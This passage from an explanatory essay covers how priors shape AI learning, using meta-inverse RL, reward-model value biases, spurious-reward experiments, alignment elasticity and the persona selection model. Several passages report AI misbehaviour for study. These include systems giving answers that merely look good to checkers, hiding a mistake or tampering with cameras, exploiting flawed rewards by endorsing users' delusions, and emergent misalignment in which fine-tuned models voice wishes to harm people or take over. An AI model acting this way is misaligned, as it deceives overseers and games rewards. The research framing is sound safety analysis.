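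Real reward functions have far more than one unknown number. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used neural networks that compute a reward directly from images. Such a network can fit five demonstrations in countless ways, most of them useless in a new room. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for starting parameters $\theta$ from which a little training on a new task leads to a good reward function. For each training task, they split the demonstrations into two sets, adjusted the parameters on the first, and measured the error on the second:

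$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the error in predicting the demonstrations, and $\alpha$ is the step size. In simple models, taking a few such steps from $\theta$ is equivalent to finding the most probable parameters under a normal prior centred on $\theta$. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a rough approximation for deep networks.

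The program trained on 1,004 tasks in simulated houses, such as walking to a cup or carrying it to the bedroom, and then received five demonstrations of each new task. In familiar houses, the rewards it inferred led to success 77.3% of the time, compared with 65.4% for networks that learned each task from scratch. In new houses, the rates were 82.6% and 76.5%. Before the program saw any demonstrations of a new task, the learned prior led to success only 20.7% of the time in familiar houses and 25.3% in new ones.

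How the tasks are combined matters too. When Xu and colleagues trained one reward function on all the tasks together and then adjusted it, it did worse than one learned from scratch. In a second, two-dimensional environment, learning from scratch caught up once it had 20 or more demonstrations, much as the evidence from the homes outweighed the designer's guess.

Xu and colleagues argue that related tasks share features, such as avoiding obstacles and keeping a reasonable distance from people, which a designer would otherwise have to list each time. The experiments support this, but only under the assumption that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. If no training house had contained a vase, the program could not have learned about vases from the demonstrations.

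### Asking a language model what people want

Language models are trained on text that describes many more homes than a robot could ever visit. *LaMPP* (2023) describes each possibility in words and uses the probability that a language model assigns to it as a prior. It then updates this prior using a separate model of the observations. LaMPP applies the method to perception and action, but a designer could also apply it to rewards. She could ask the model how likely an owner is to be upset about a broken vase, and how likely they are to be upset about a footprint on the rug, instead of giving the vase and rug hypotheses 50% each.

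*Language and Experience* (Colas et al., 2026) reports experiments and simulations with ten video games in which advice in words reduced risky interactions and sped up key discoveries, both for people and for computational models. This suggests that language can carry useful warnings and make exploration safer, although knowing how to avoid danger in a game is easier than knowing what a household wants.

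A language model's prior may also be too hard to override with data. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2025) had language models write hypotheses to explain labelled examples. Removing the examples barely reduced the quality of the hypotheses, which suggests they came mostly from what the models already knew. The prior was hard to override even when the researchers flipped the labels. A strong prior helps a robot in an ordinary home, where the model's expectations are right, but it could mislead a robot that works for a potter who wants her failed vases smashed. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) suggests a remedy, which is to use the language model only to propose hypotheses and to weigh them against the data in a separate Bayesian calculation, with a prior fitted to human judgements.

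Some writers, including Matthew Barnett, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, argue more generally that large language models already represent human values well, which would make much of the specification problem easier than people once feared. Text is full of moral judgements, and models' verdicts on ordinary cases are not obviously worse than people's. Developers can often make a reward model by adding a small component to a language model, which suggests that most of the necessary knowledge was already there. Judging whether an outcome is good is also usually easier than bringing it about.

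The usual answer is that a system can represent values without acting on them. A swindler may know what his victim wants. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, received a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the signs were reversed, the same training would produce a program that is very good at losing, and it would need just as much knowledge of chess. A delivery robot trained on the reward that ignores the vase might correctly predict that its owner will be upset and still take the shortcut.

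Defenders can reply that the designer should use the model's knowledge as the reward, by asking it to judge what the robot does. This is better than listing vases by hand, but the designer still has to choose the question. "Would the owner be pleased with this delivery?" can reward a robot for hiding a mistake, while "Would the owner be pleased if she had seen the whole delivery?" would not. A judge that is shown only behaviour also cannot reward good motives directly. If it gives points for confessing to misconduct, the robot may learn to confess whether or not it did anything wrong. Knowledge of values makes specification easier, but someone still has to specify how the robot should use it.

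### Letting people judge readable hypotheses

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that a neural network's prior is itself a safety problem. He made the argument and proposed a remedy in two posts, *Better priors as a safety problem* and *Learning the prior*, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) explains both. A network's prior is implicit in what its architecture and training procedure make easy to learn, which can be very different from what a person would find plausible.

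Suppose developers train a network to answer questions, but can check only some of the answers. The network could learn to give the true answer or the one that looks best to the people checking. Both policies do equally well on every question people can check, and Christiano argued that the second may be simpler, so the network might learn it instead. He also worried that a network might learn a program that has its own goals and predicts well only as long as that serves them.

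His remedy was to take the prior from people instead. Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains it with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in the labelled photos are on snow, while some of those in a new set are on grass. The labelled photos are equally consistent with "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with many white pixels at the bottom". A network may well learn the second rule, but a person would find the first far more plausible.

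The method searches for a text $Z$, containing background claims and instructions, that maximises

$$\log P_H(Z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, Z)$$

The first term is how plausible people find $Z$ before seeing the data. The second adds up, over all the labelled photos, how probable people would find the correct label $y_i$ for photo $x_i$ if they assumed $Z$. People judge only the text and one photo at a time, so they never need to absorb the whole dataset. The search requires too many judgements to collect by hand, so networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement. People then use the highest-scoring text to label a random sample of the new photos, and a network learns from these labels to label the rest.

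If people find the wolf-like description 100,000 times as plausible as the one about white pixels, it keeps that advantage whether there are a thousand labelled photos or a billion. Such judgements could also settle the choice between the vase and the rug, which no number of walks could do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, people are supplying a normative assumption. Christiano's proposal would collect such assumptions one readable claim at a time, and it relies on judgements that people make well in ordinary cases.

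In this scheme, networks only have to handle cases like those they trained on, which is what they do best. The scheme doesn't prevent disastrous answers that are too rare to show up in training.

A larger difficulty is that words may not be able to efficiently express everything a vision network knows, or explain protein folding to a person who has to use the explanation. Barnes doubts that they can, and considers replacing the text with a network whose parts carry written labels. People would then have to check that a part labelled "husky" isn't detecting snow instead. She calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

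*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that judging a very long text $Z$ is harder than using it. To label one photo, a person needs only the relevant page, but the plausibility of the text depends on all its pages together. If the text makes 1,000 claims that each look 99% likely, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 23,000 if the claims are independent, but could be 99% if they are all true or all false together. A reader who sees a few pages at a time can't tell which case applies. Christiano hoped that AI systems could help, for instance by debating the text in front of a human judge. Geoffrey Irving thought in 2022 that $Z$ would probably end up as network weights, in which case people would again have to interpret a network instead of reading a text.

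*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) has since provided some related experimental evidence. The researchers kept what a system learns readable by changing a language model's written instructions instead of its weights. A second language model reviewed the first one's answers and rewards, proposed better instructions, and kept the versions that scored highest. The researchers tested this in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI advice, but not those of sceptical users. The resulting instructions described this strategy openly, with separate rules for "believers" and "skeptics". When the researchers had the exploitative instructions removed, the flawed reward generally fell, and performance on the intended goal improved.

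In two of the three settings, however, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning. The instructions can also leave out things the model already does. In an early version of one setting, the model left out self-criticism before any optimisation, so there was no need to instruct it to. Sometimes a harmless-looking remnant, such as advice to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance", still led the model to endorse delusions after the main instruction was gone. Someone reading the instructions can therefore miss part of the prior, because some of it is in the model that follows them. Biddulph and colleagues also optimised for reward, without asking people how plausible the instructions were, so they tested the readable format but not Christiano's way of choosing between hypotheses. A commenter on their post saw strong similarities with imitative generalisation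 and knew of no empirical work on that method itself.

### Does the choice ever stop mattering?

The regress objection is that a program that learns a prior needs a prior of its own. In the vase model, the designer still chose $m_0$, $\tau$ and the normal distributions. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021) starts from a "meta-prior" that the learner knows in advance. *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners* (2015) analyses a model with an extra level, but the top level is again a normal distribution with a given variance. *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling* (2025) uses the data to select a prior, but from a set that someone has supplied. Large-scale training has equivalents of all these choices, because developers pick the corpus and the architecture. In Christiano's scheme, someone also picks the people who judge what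 is plausible.

Adding levels of priors never removes the need to choose the top one, but it can make that choice unimportant. The designer's guess of 0 had almost no effect after 99 homes. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) goes much further. It trains a network only on artificial sequences from a hand-designed prior that contains no language, so everything the network learns about a real language comes from the text it is then given as input. A person still has to choose the top-level prior, but evidently a very general one can leave much of the learning to the data.

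There is also a bound on how much an imperfect prior can cost. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied Thompson sampling, in which a learner draws one hypothesis from its posterior at each step and takes the action that is best under it. If the learner uses a prior $P'$ when the true one is $P$, its expected total reward over $H$ steps changes by at most

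$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, P') \cdot B$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event, and $B$ is the largest possible gap between the best and worst actions. With $B = 1$ and a TV of 0.001, the loss over ten steps is at most 0.2 points. Over 500 steps the bound is 500 points, which is uninformative because the learner couldn't lose more than that anyway. But in very long tasks, a learner can usually recover from a poor prior if it gives the truth a small probability. Simchowitz and colleagues call this condition a "grain of truth". For shorter tasks, they recommend using several early tasks to estimate the prior.

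These results answer the regress objection well when the learner observes the reward its designer intended. If the designer of a delivery robot forgot about vases, the robot instead observes a reward of 3 for the shortcut, and a better prior over such rewards would only help it find the shortcut sooner.

A similar result holds for prediction in general. A prior $P$ is universal if, for every computable prior $Q$, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that $P(x) > c\,Q(x)$ for all data $x$. The total extra prediction error from using $P$ instead of $Q$ is then less than $\log_2(1/c)$ bits, however much data arrives. If $c$ is $2^{-1000}$, that is 1,000 bits, which is negligible over a billion observations. So two designers with different universal priors will end up making nearly the same predictions about the data they keep receiving, but the theorem doesn't imply that they will agree about anything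 the data never show.

A learned prior can also lack the grain of truth. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) found that when the true function lay outside the support of the prior used in training, the network's predictions tended to converge to wrong answers. More data also does not correct a biased choice of tasks. Suppose the designer collects her data only in furnished rental flats, where the average penalty for a broken vase is 2, instead of the 10 that is right for family homes. After 10,000 flats, the robot's estimate is about 2 with a standard error of 0.05, which is precise but wrong for family homes. Pretraining has the same weakness, since a corpus contains what people chose to write and developers chose to keep, and a model can pick up unwanted tendencies from it.

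More data of the same kind also can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same data. Suppose the robot forms only one estimate in each home. It can then learn that the total variance is 25, but not how much of that comes from real differences between homes. Real differences could account for 9 and the robot's errors for 16, or real differences for 16 and errors for 9. In a new home where the first estimate is 0, the robot would estimate the penalty at 6.4 under the first split and 3.6 under the second. If going around the vase loses 5 points, the robot goes around it under the first split and breaks it under the second. Even after a million more homes with one estimate each, the choice would still depend on the top-level prior. A second independent estimate in each of a few hundred homes would largely determine which split is right.

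To settle which of several competing hypotheses is right, a corpus must contain cases in which they disagree, and this is the best argument for learning from large and varied corpora. People write about vases on tables, on bare floors and in museums, and often explain why they were careful, so text can settle questions that watching people walk cannot.

For some hypotheses, such cases are hard to obtain from people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a system that predicts what cameras will show and plans actions whose predicted footage looks good, which could include tampering with the cameras. Suppose the delivery robot cracks the vase and turns the damaged side to the wall. People who label the footage will call the delivery a success, so their labels fit both "people want the vase intact" and "people want the vase to look intact on camera". Having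 more people label the same footage would not distinguish these hypotheses, but adding a camera behind the vase would.

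## Does later training overrule the prior?

If training on a task's data reliably corrected a bad prior, designers would not need to choose the prior carefully. Statisticians can state when data will correct the prior of a learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly. But neural-network training follows Bayes' rule loosely at best, so for language models the evidence has to come from experiments.

### When a prior washes out

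Let $R^*$ be the true hypothesis and $R$ a rival, and suppose the robot makes $n$ independent observations $d_1, \dots, d_n$. Taking logarithms of the odds form of Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(R^*\mid D)}{P(R\mid D)} = \log\frac{P(R^*)}{P(R)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(d_i\mid R^*)}{P(d_i\mid R)}$$

The prior contributes a fixed amount to the log odds between two hypotheses. Each observation adds, on average, the KL divergence between their predictions, so the total from the observations keeps growing and eventually outweighs any finite prior odds. Statisticians describe this by saying that the prior washes out.

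For later training to overrule the prior, the truth has to be in the prior's support and be identifiable. If the truth isn't in the support, the posterior settles on whichever available hypothesis makes the closest predictions. If a rival hypothesis predicts exactly the same observations as the truth, no observation adds evidence for one over the other, as with the vase and the rug.

Even when data can identify the true hypothesis, overcoming a low prior can take many observations. In the vase example, eleven careful walks overcame odds of a million to one because each supplied about 1.3 of the 13.8 nats needed. But if the true hypothesis gives the careful route a probability of 51% and the rival hypothesis gives it 50%, each observation supplies only 0.0002 nats on average, so the robot needs about 69,000 observations.

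Neural networks rarely meet the identifiability condition, because many settings of their parameters fit the training data equally well. A simple reward model shows what can happen then. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of outputs, from which a person has picked the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model says that she picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(y) = w^\top \phi(y)$. If she picks $y_1$, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

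$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - P)\,\big(\phi(y_1) - \phi(y_2)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is the probability that the model gave to her choice. A weight therefore moves only if the two outputs differ in its feature. Suppose people compare videos of deliveries, and no pair differs in whether a vase broke. A model that started with a vase weight of −10 still has −10 after a million pairs, and one that started with 0 still has 0. In a deep network the features overlap, so training on one thing can change another. Whether this removes differences that came from the starting point is something researchers have to measure.

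### Reward models that inherit values

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, so a pretrained prior can enter post-training through both the reference policy and the reward. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the original language model remains in the reward.

They built on exhaustive token search, a method that Christian and others introduced in 2025. It has a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The 2025 study covered ten leading reward models, each based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". A Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained it on the same preference data.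 The choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how much the ten models' token rankings differed.

For the larger comparison, Christian and colleagues gave the same ten models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring every token 54 times would have taken a lot of compute, so they scored 263 words from a dictionary that psychologists use to classify values. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed.

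The group averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's $d$). By convention this is a medium effect, and two bell curves that far apart still overlap by more than 80%. The difference is easier to see in the highest-scoring answers, which matter most when a policy is trained to maximise the reward. The top ten tokens of the Gemma-based models included five communion words on average and no agency words. Those of the Llama-based models also included more communion words than agency words, but with a smaller gap (3.7 to 2.3).

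A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction when the question was about the worst thing, so they may reflect how readily a model rewards certain words in any answer rather than what it rates as good.

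The ten models also differ in more than their base. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore compared small Gemma and Llama language models directly, and found the difference in the probabilities these models gave to the same kinds of words, both before and after instruction tuning.

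They also used the KL-regularised optimum in reverse. Solving $\pi^* \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$ for the reward shows which reward would turn one language model, $\pi_1$, into another, $\pi_2$:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y)}{\pi_1(y)} + \text{constant}$$

So the difference between two priors is a reward function. The formula gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted each score by the token's average probability under the two models. To test the weighted score, they trained a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and the score recovered those words. They then asked which reward would turn Gemma into Llama. In all 21 pairings of models from the two families, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

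### How much preference data it takes

To see whether training could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. Each pair of runs used the same preference data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for words like "neighbors", while the Llama-based model moved towards "marriages" and "families". The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

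They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion words even more than Gemma did, and its gap with Llama did not narrow during training, even with the most data.

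The gap was also striking in two existing reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But those researchers had added a regulariser that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. Christian and colleagues say that separating the two would take more targeted experiments. They tested only two dimensions of value in the controlled runs, and they warn that removing biases along many dimensions at once may take more data. The controlled runs used small models, and one-word answers limit the questions researchers can ask, although the 2025 study found similar patterns in longer answers. Training used low-rank adaptation, which restricts how a network can change, so full training might close the gap sooner.

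These results show that the preference data did not determine whether a model ranked love or freedom as the greatest thing. They don't show that either model is wrong, since the question has no correct answer. One possible reason, based on the linear reward model, is that people's choices between two explanations of a tax form reveal a lot about clarity but very little about love and freedom, so the starting point decides most of the ranking. Christian and colleagues conclude that safety work has to begin at pretraining, as experiments with "alignment pretraining" try to do.

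### Better mathematics from random rewards

Preference data carry some information about what people want, but *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with rewards that carried none. It used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average reward more likely. In ordinary training for mathematics, a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Shao and colleagues replaced this with a series of worse rewards and measured how much the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on the MATH-500 benchmark.

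| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or got worse under random and wrong rewards, though correct rewards still improved OLMo2. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage for Qwen on AIME 2025, a competition held after the developers had collected the models' training data. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on it by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

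Shao and colleagues looked for and found a habit from pretraining that random rewards might have strengthened. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its reasoning as Python code, although it cannot run the code. Before training with spurious rewards, it used code in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After the training, it used code in over 90% of its answers. This increase explains only part of the gain in accuracy. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% code would have added about 8 points, and going to 100% would have added 11.5.

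The first version of Shao and colleagues' paper did not settle how a random reward could strengthen anything. Their February 2026 revision attributed the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Clipping sets a band around the old probability, for example from 0.8 to 1.2 times its value. Inside the band, random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so the pushes cancel out. Above the band, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, and below the band it does the opposite.

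*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example. If a token has a probability of 0.85, the top of its band is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The downward correction therefore never applies, but the upward one does whenever the probability falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6 and can leave it on either side. On average, random rewards therefore make a model's most likely choices even more likely. Whether this improves its mathematics depends on what those choices were.

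### The dispute over contaminated tests

Wu and colleagues accept the clipping mechanism but think it strengthened recall of memorized problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen never completed a problem exactly. These results are strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data included MATH-500.

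Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved Qwen's performance steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. They conclude that contamination is the main explanation for the gains on MATH-500. However, the new problems were also a different kind of task, and because the answers had long decimals, the researchers replaced the usual right-or-wrong reward with a graded one. The experiment therefore isolates memorisation less cleanly than a fresh set of MATH-style problems would.

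Some of the reported gain may only reflect starting scores that were measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including "Spurious Rewards", with scores from official releases and standardised evaluations. In most of the papers the starting scores were much too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when tested properly. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much better without the official chat template, and that much of its apparent improvement only brought it back to that level.

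*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third explanation: a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so a random reward has fewer to reinforce. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so they do not settle which explanation is right.

The most recent experiments make it hard to attribute every gain to contamination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic problems to compare two checkpoints of OLMo2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from after a further 5 billion tokens of midtraining on a smaller, curated mix. Both were trained on the same saved answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained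 4.5. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Both checkpoints trained on the same number of rewarded mistakes, so that number cannot explain why the later one gained more.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning, the best run's score on real test problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A prompt that only mentioned mathematics was enough to bring out behaviour that random rewards could strengthen.

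The best runs make the effect look larger than it usually is. One run of the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain in that condition was only 4.5 points. A developer would need correct answers to find the best run, because random rewards don't identify it. Still, the averages show that a little more pretraining can change how a model responds to the same later data.

### Reverting towards pretraining

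Later training can also appear to override the prior and then lose some of its effect. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when fine-tuned further, a property it calls elasticity. The paper's theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity among datasets, and it compresses best overall by prioritising the largest.

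Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. Pulling on the chain stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one, and here the size of a dataset plays the role of stiffness. If $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset when new data disturb the model, then

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

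up to constant factors. Suppose pretraining used 2 trillion tokens and safety training used 10 million. The same disturbance would then worsen the model's fit to the safety data about 200,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The theorem assumes that the model compresses all the datasets jointly. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues list as their main theoretical limitation. Actual fine-tuning uses only the newest data, so the order of the datasets matters in a way that the spring analogy does not capture.

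Their experiments tested two predictions. One is that moving a model away from pretraining is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones (forwards), and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards had a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, so the loss could be lower because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text, even if moving away from pretraining is no harder.

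The other prediction is that a model rebounds faster when training has moved it further. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more positive training fell faster at first and then levelled off. This is partly expected, because a model that assigns unsafe answers a very low probability gets larger updates when trained on them. But the models with more positive training also ended up worse than the others after the negative examples, which larger updates alone do not obviously explain.

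The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and checkpoints of TinyLlama after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. They did not test models throughout pretraining and alignment, which would have cost too much. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) has since extended the idea from whole datasets to individual training examples.

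The important result for a designer is that a few hundred unsafe examples could undo much of the effect of several thousand earlier ones. But the unsafe examples came last, so the experiment shows how easy recent training is to overrule as much as how hard pretraining is to overrule. Fine-tuning on neutral text would be a better test of whether a model reverts by itself.

### Where the data won

A reward that consistently favoured one kind of answer overruled the model's earlier tendencies. On Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored higher than the best of sixteen attempts by the model before this training. When they rewarded wrong answers instead, the model's arithmetic quickly collapsed.

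How much a model improves with correct rewards still depends on its starting point. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not beat its own best of sixteen attempts even when trained with correct rewards. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo2 checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of their problems before training. With correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%, a difference that their initial scores did not predict.

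Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the same relationship in chess, where they could control everything a model learned from. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with checkable solutions. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts its training text) predicted final performance well. Models also improved faster roughly in proportion to the amount of pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

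Shen and colleagues also found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never played. This counts against the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing preferences. However, chess is a favourable case, because a position has few legal moves and a program can check the solution.

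Under the KL-regularised optimum, reward can make a rare behaviour common but leave an extremely rare one rare. Suppose a correct move earns one point more than the alternatives and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy plays it about 96% of the time if its prior probability is one in a thousand, but only about 0.002% of the time if its prior probability is one in a billion. Even with no KL penalty, a learner would need about a billion attempts to discover the second move, so training will probably never find it, although it is technically within the prior's support.

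Later training therefore overrules a prior when the data favour one behaviour over another and the model already tries the favoured behaviour often enough to learn from it. Correct rewards in chess and arithmetic met both conditions. Preference pairs contained little information about love and freedom, and coin-toss rewards contained none about mathematics, so the starting model had much more influence on the result in those cases.

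If breaking a vase saves the delivery robot time, training overrules a careful prior unless a penalty is strong enough to prevent this. If breaking one saves no time, the reward doesn't push the robot to change, and it may keep whatever habit it started with. A prior that came from careful people would then keep the vase safe, as defenders of priors hope, but a bad habit that doesn't affect delivery time could also survive training.

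## Do pretrained priors carry unwanted dispositions, and can developers choose them?

A language model can learn dispositions from its corpus because predicting text often means predicting what somebody will do. Suppose a removal man in a story is late and has a vase in his way. To continue the story well, a model has to estimate whether he goes around the vase, which depends on how careful he is. A large corpus describes both careful and careless people, as well as many robots and computers, some of which turn on their owners.

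The model's probability for a reply $y$ to a message $x$ is then an average over the characters $c$ who might be speaking:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

The factor $P(y \mid x, c)$ represents knowledge of how each character behaves. The factor $P(c \mid x)$ is closer to a disposition, because it determines whose behaviour the model produces. A model may be able to predict exactly what a malicious assistant would write but almost never write it, if it gives that character a very low probability. No real network stores the two factors separately, so the formula is only a way of thinking about what a model learns from a corpus.

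### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, use this idea to explain how AI assistants behave. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, taken from real people, fiction and descriptions of AI systems. Post-training then selects one, the Assistant, and refines its traits. They credit the general idea to earlier writers.

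Marks and colleagues describe an example in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded this particular goal. Because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, the example doesn't show that the model had one. It does suggest that the model draws on such writing to fill in the details of an AI's character.

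Training a model on descriptions of a character can also change how it plays that character. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. If this works for a language, it might work for honesty, and developers could then choose part of the prior by choosing how the corpus describes AI.

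### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for the persona selection model comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model to write code with security holes in reply to ordinary programming requests. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training on a narrow bad behavior produces a broad bad trait.

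Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of character would write such code. If fine-tuning works roughly like Bayes' rule, a training example changes the probability of each character according to

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\, P(c)$$

Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.1% that the Assistant is malicious and 99.9% that it is helpful. Suppose also that a helpful assistant leaves an unrequested security hole in 1% of programs, and a malicious one does so in 50%. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. The probability of malice is about 5% after one example, 71% after two and 99% after three. These invented numbers show how a few examples of insecure code could change a model's answers about people.

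The same reasoning also covers a case that isn't misalignment. A model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when the country did have 38 states.

Marks and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a feature in GPT-4o, a pattern of internal activity, that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This is better evidence than the behaviour alone, because fine-tuning could have built a new mechanism for harmful replies but seems to have used an existing one.

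This makes a flawed reward more harmful. If a language model controlled the delivery robot, a reward for the shortcut might teach it to break vases and also make it more like someone who doesn't care about other people's property.

### How much the model leaves out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. If it is complete, understanding the Assistant's character is enough to predict what the system will do. At one end of the range of views they describe, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other end, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals.

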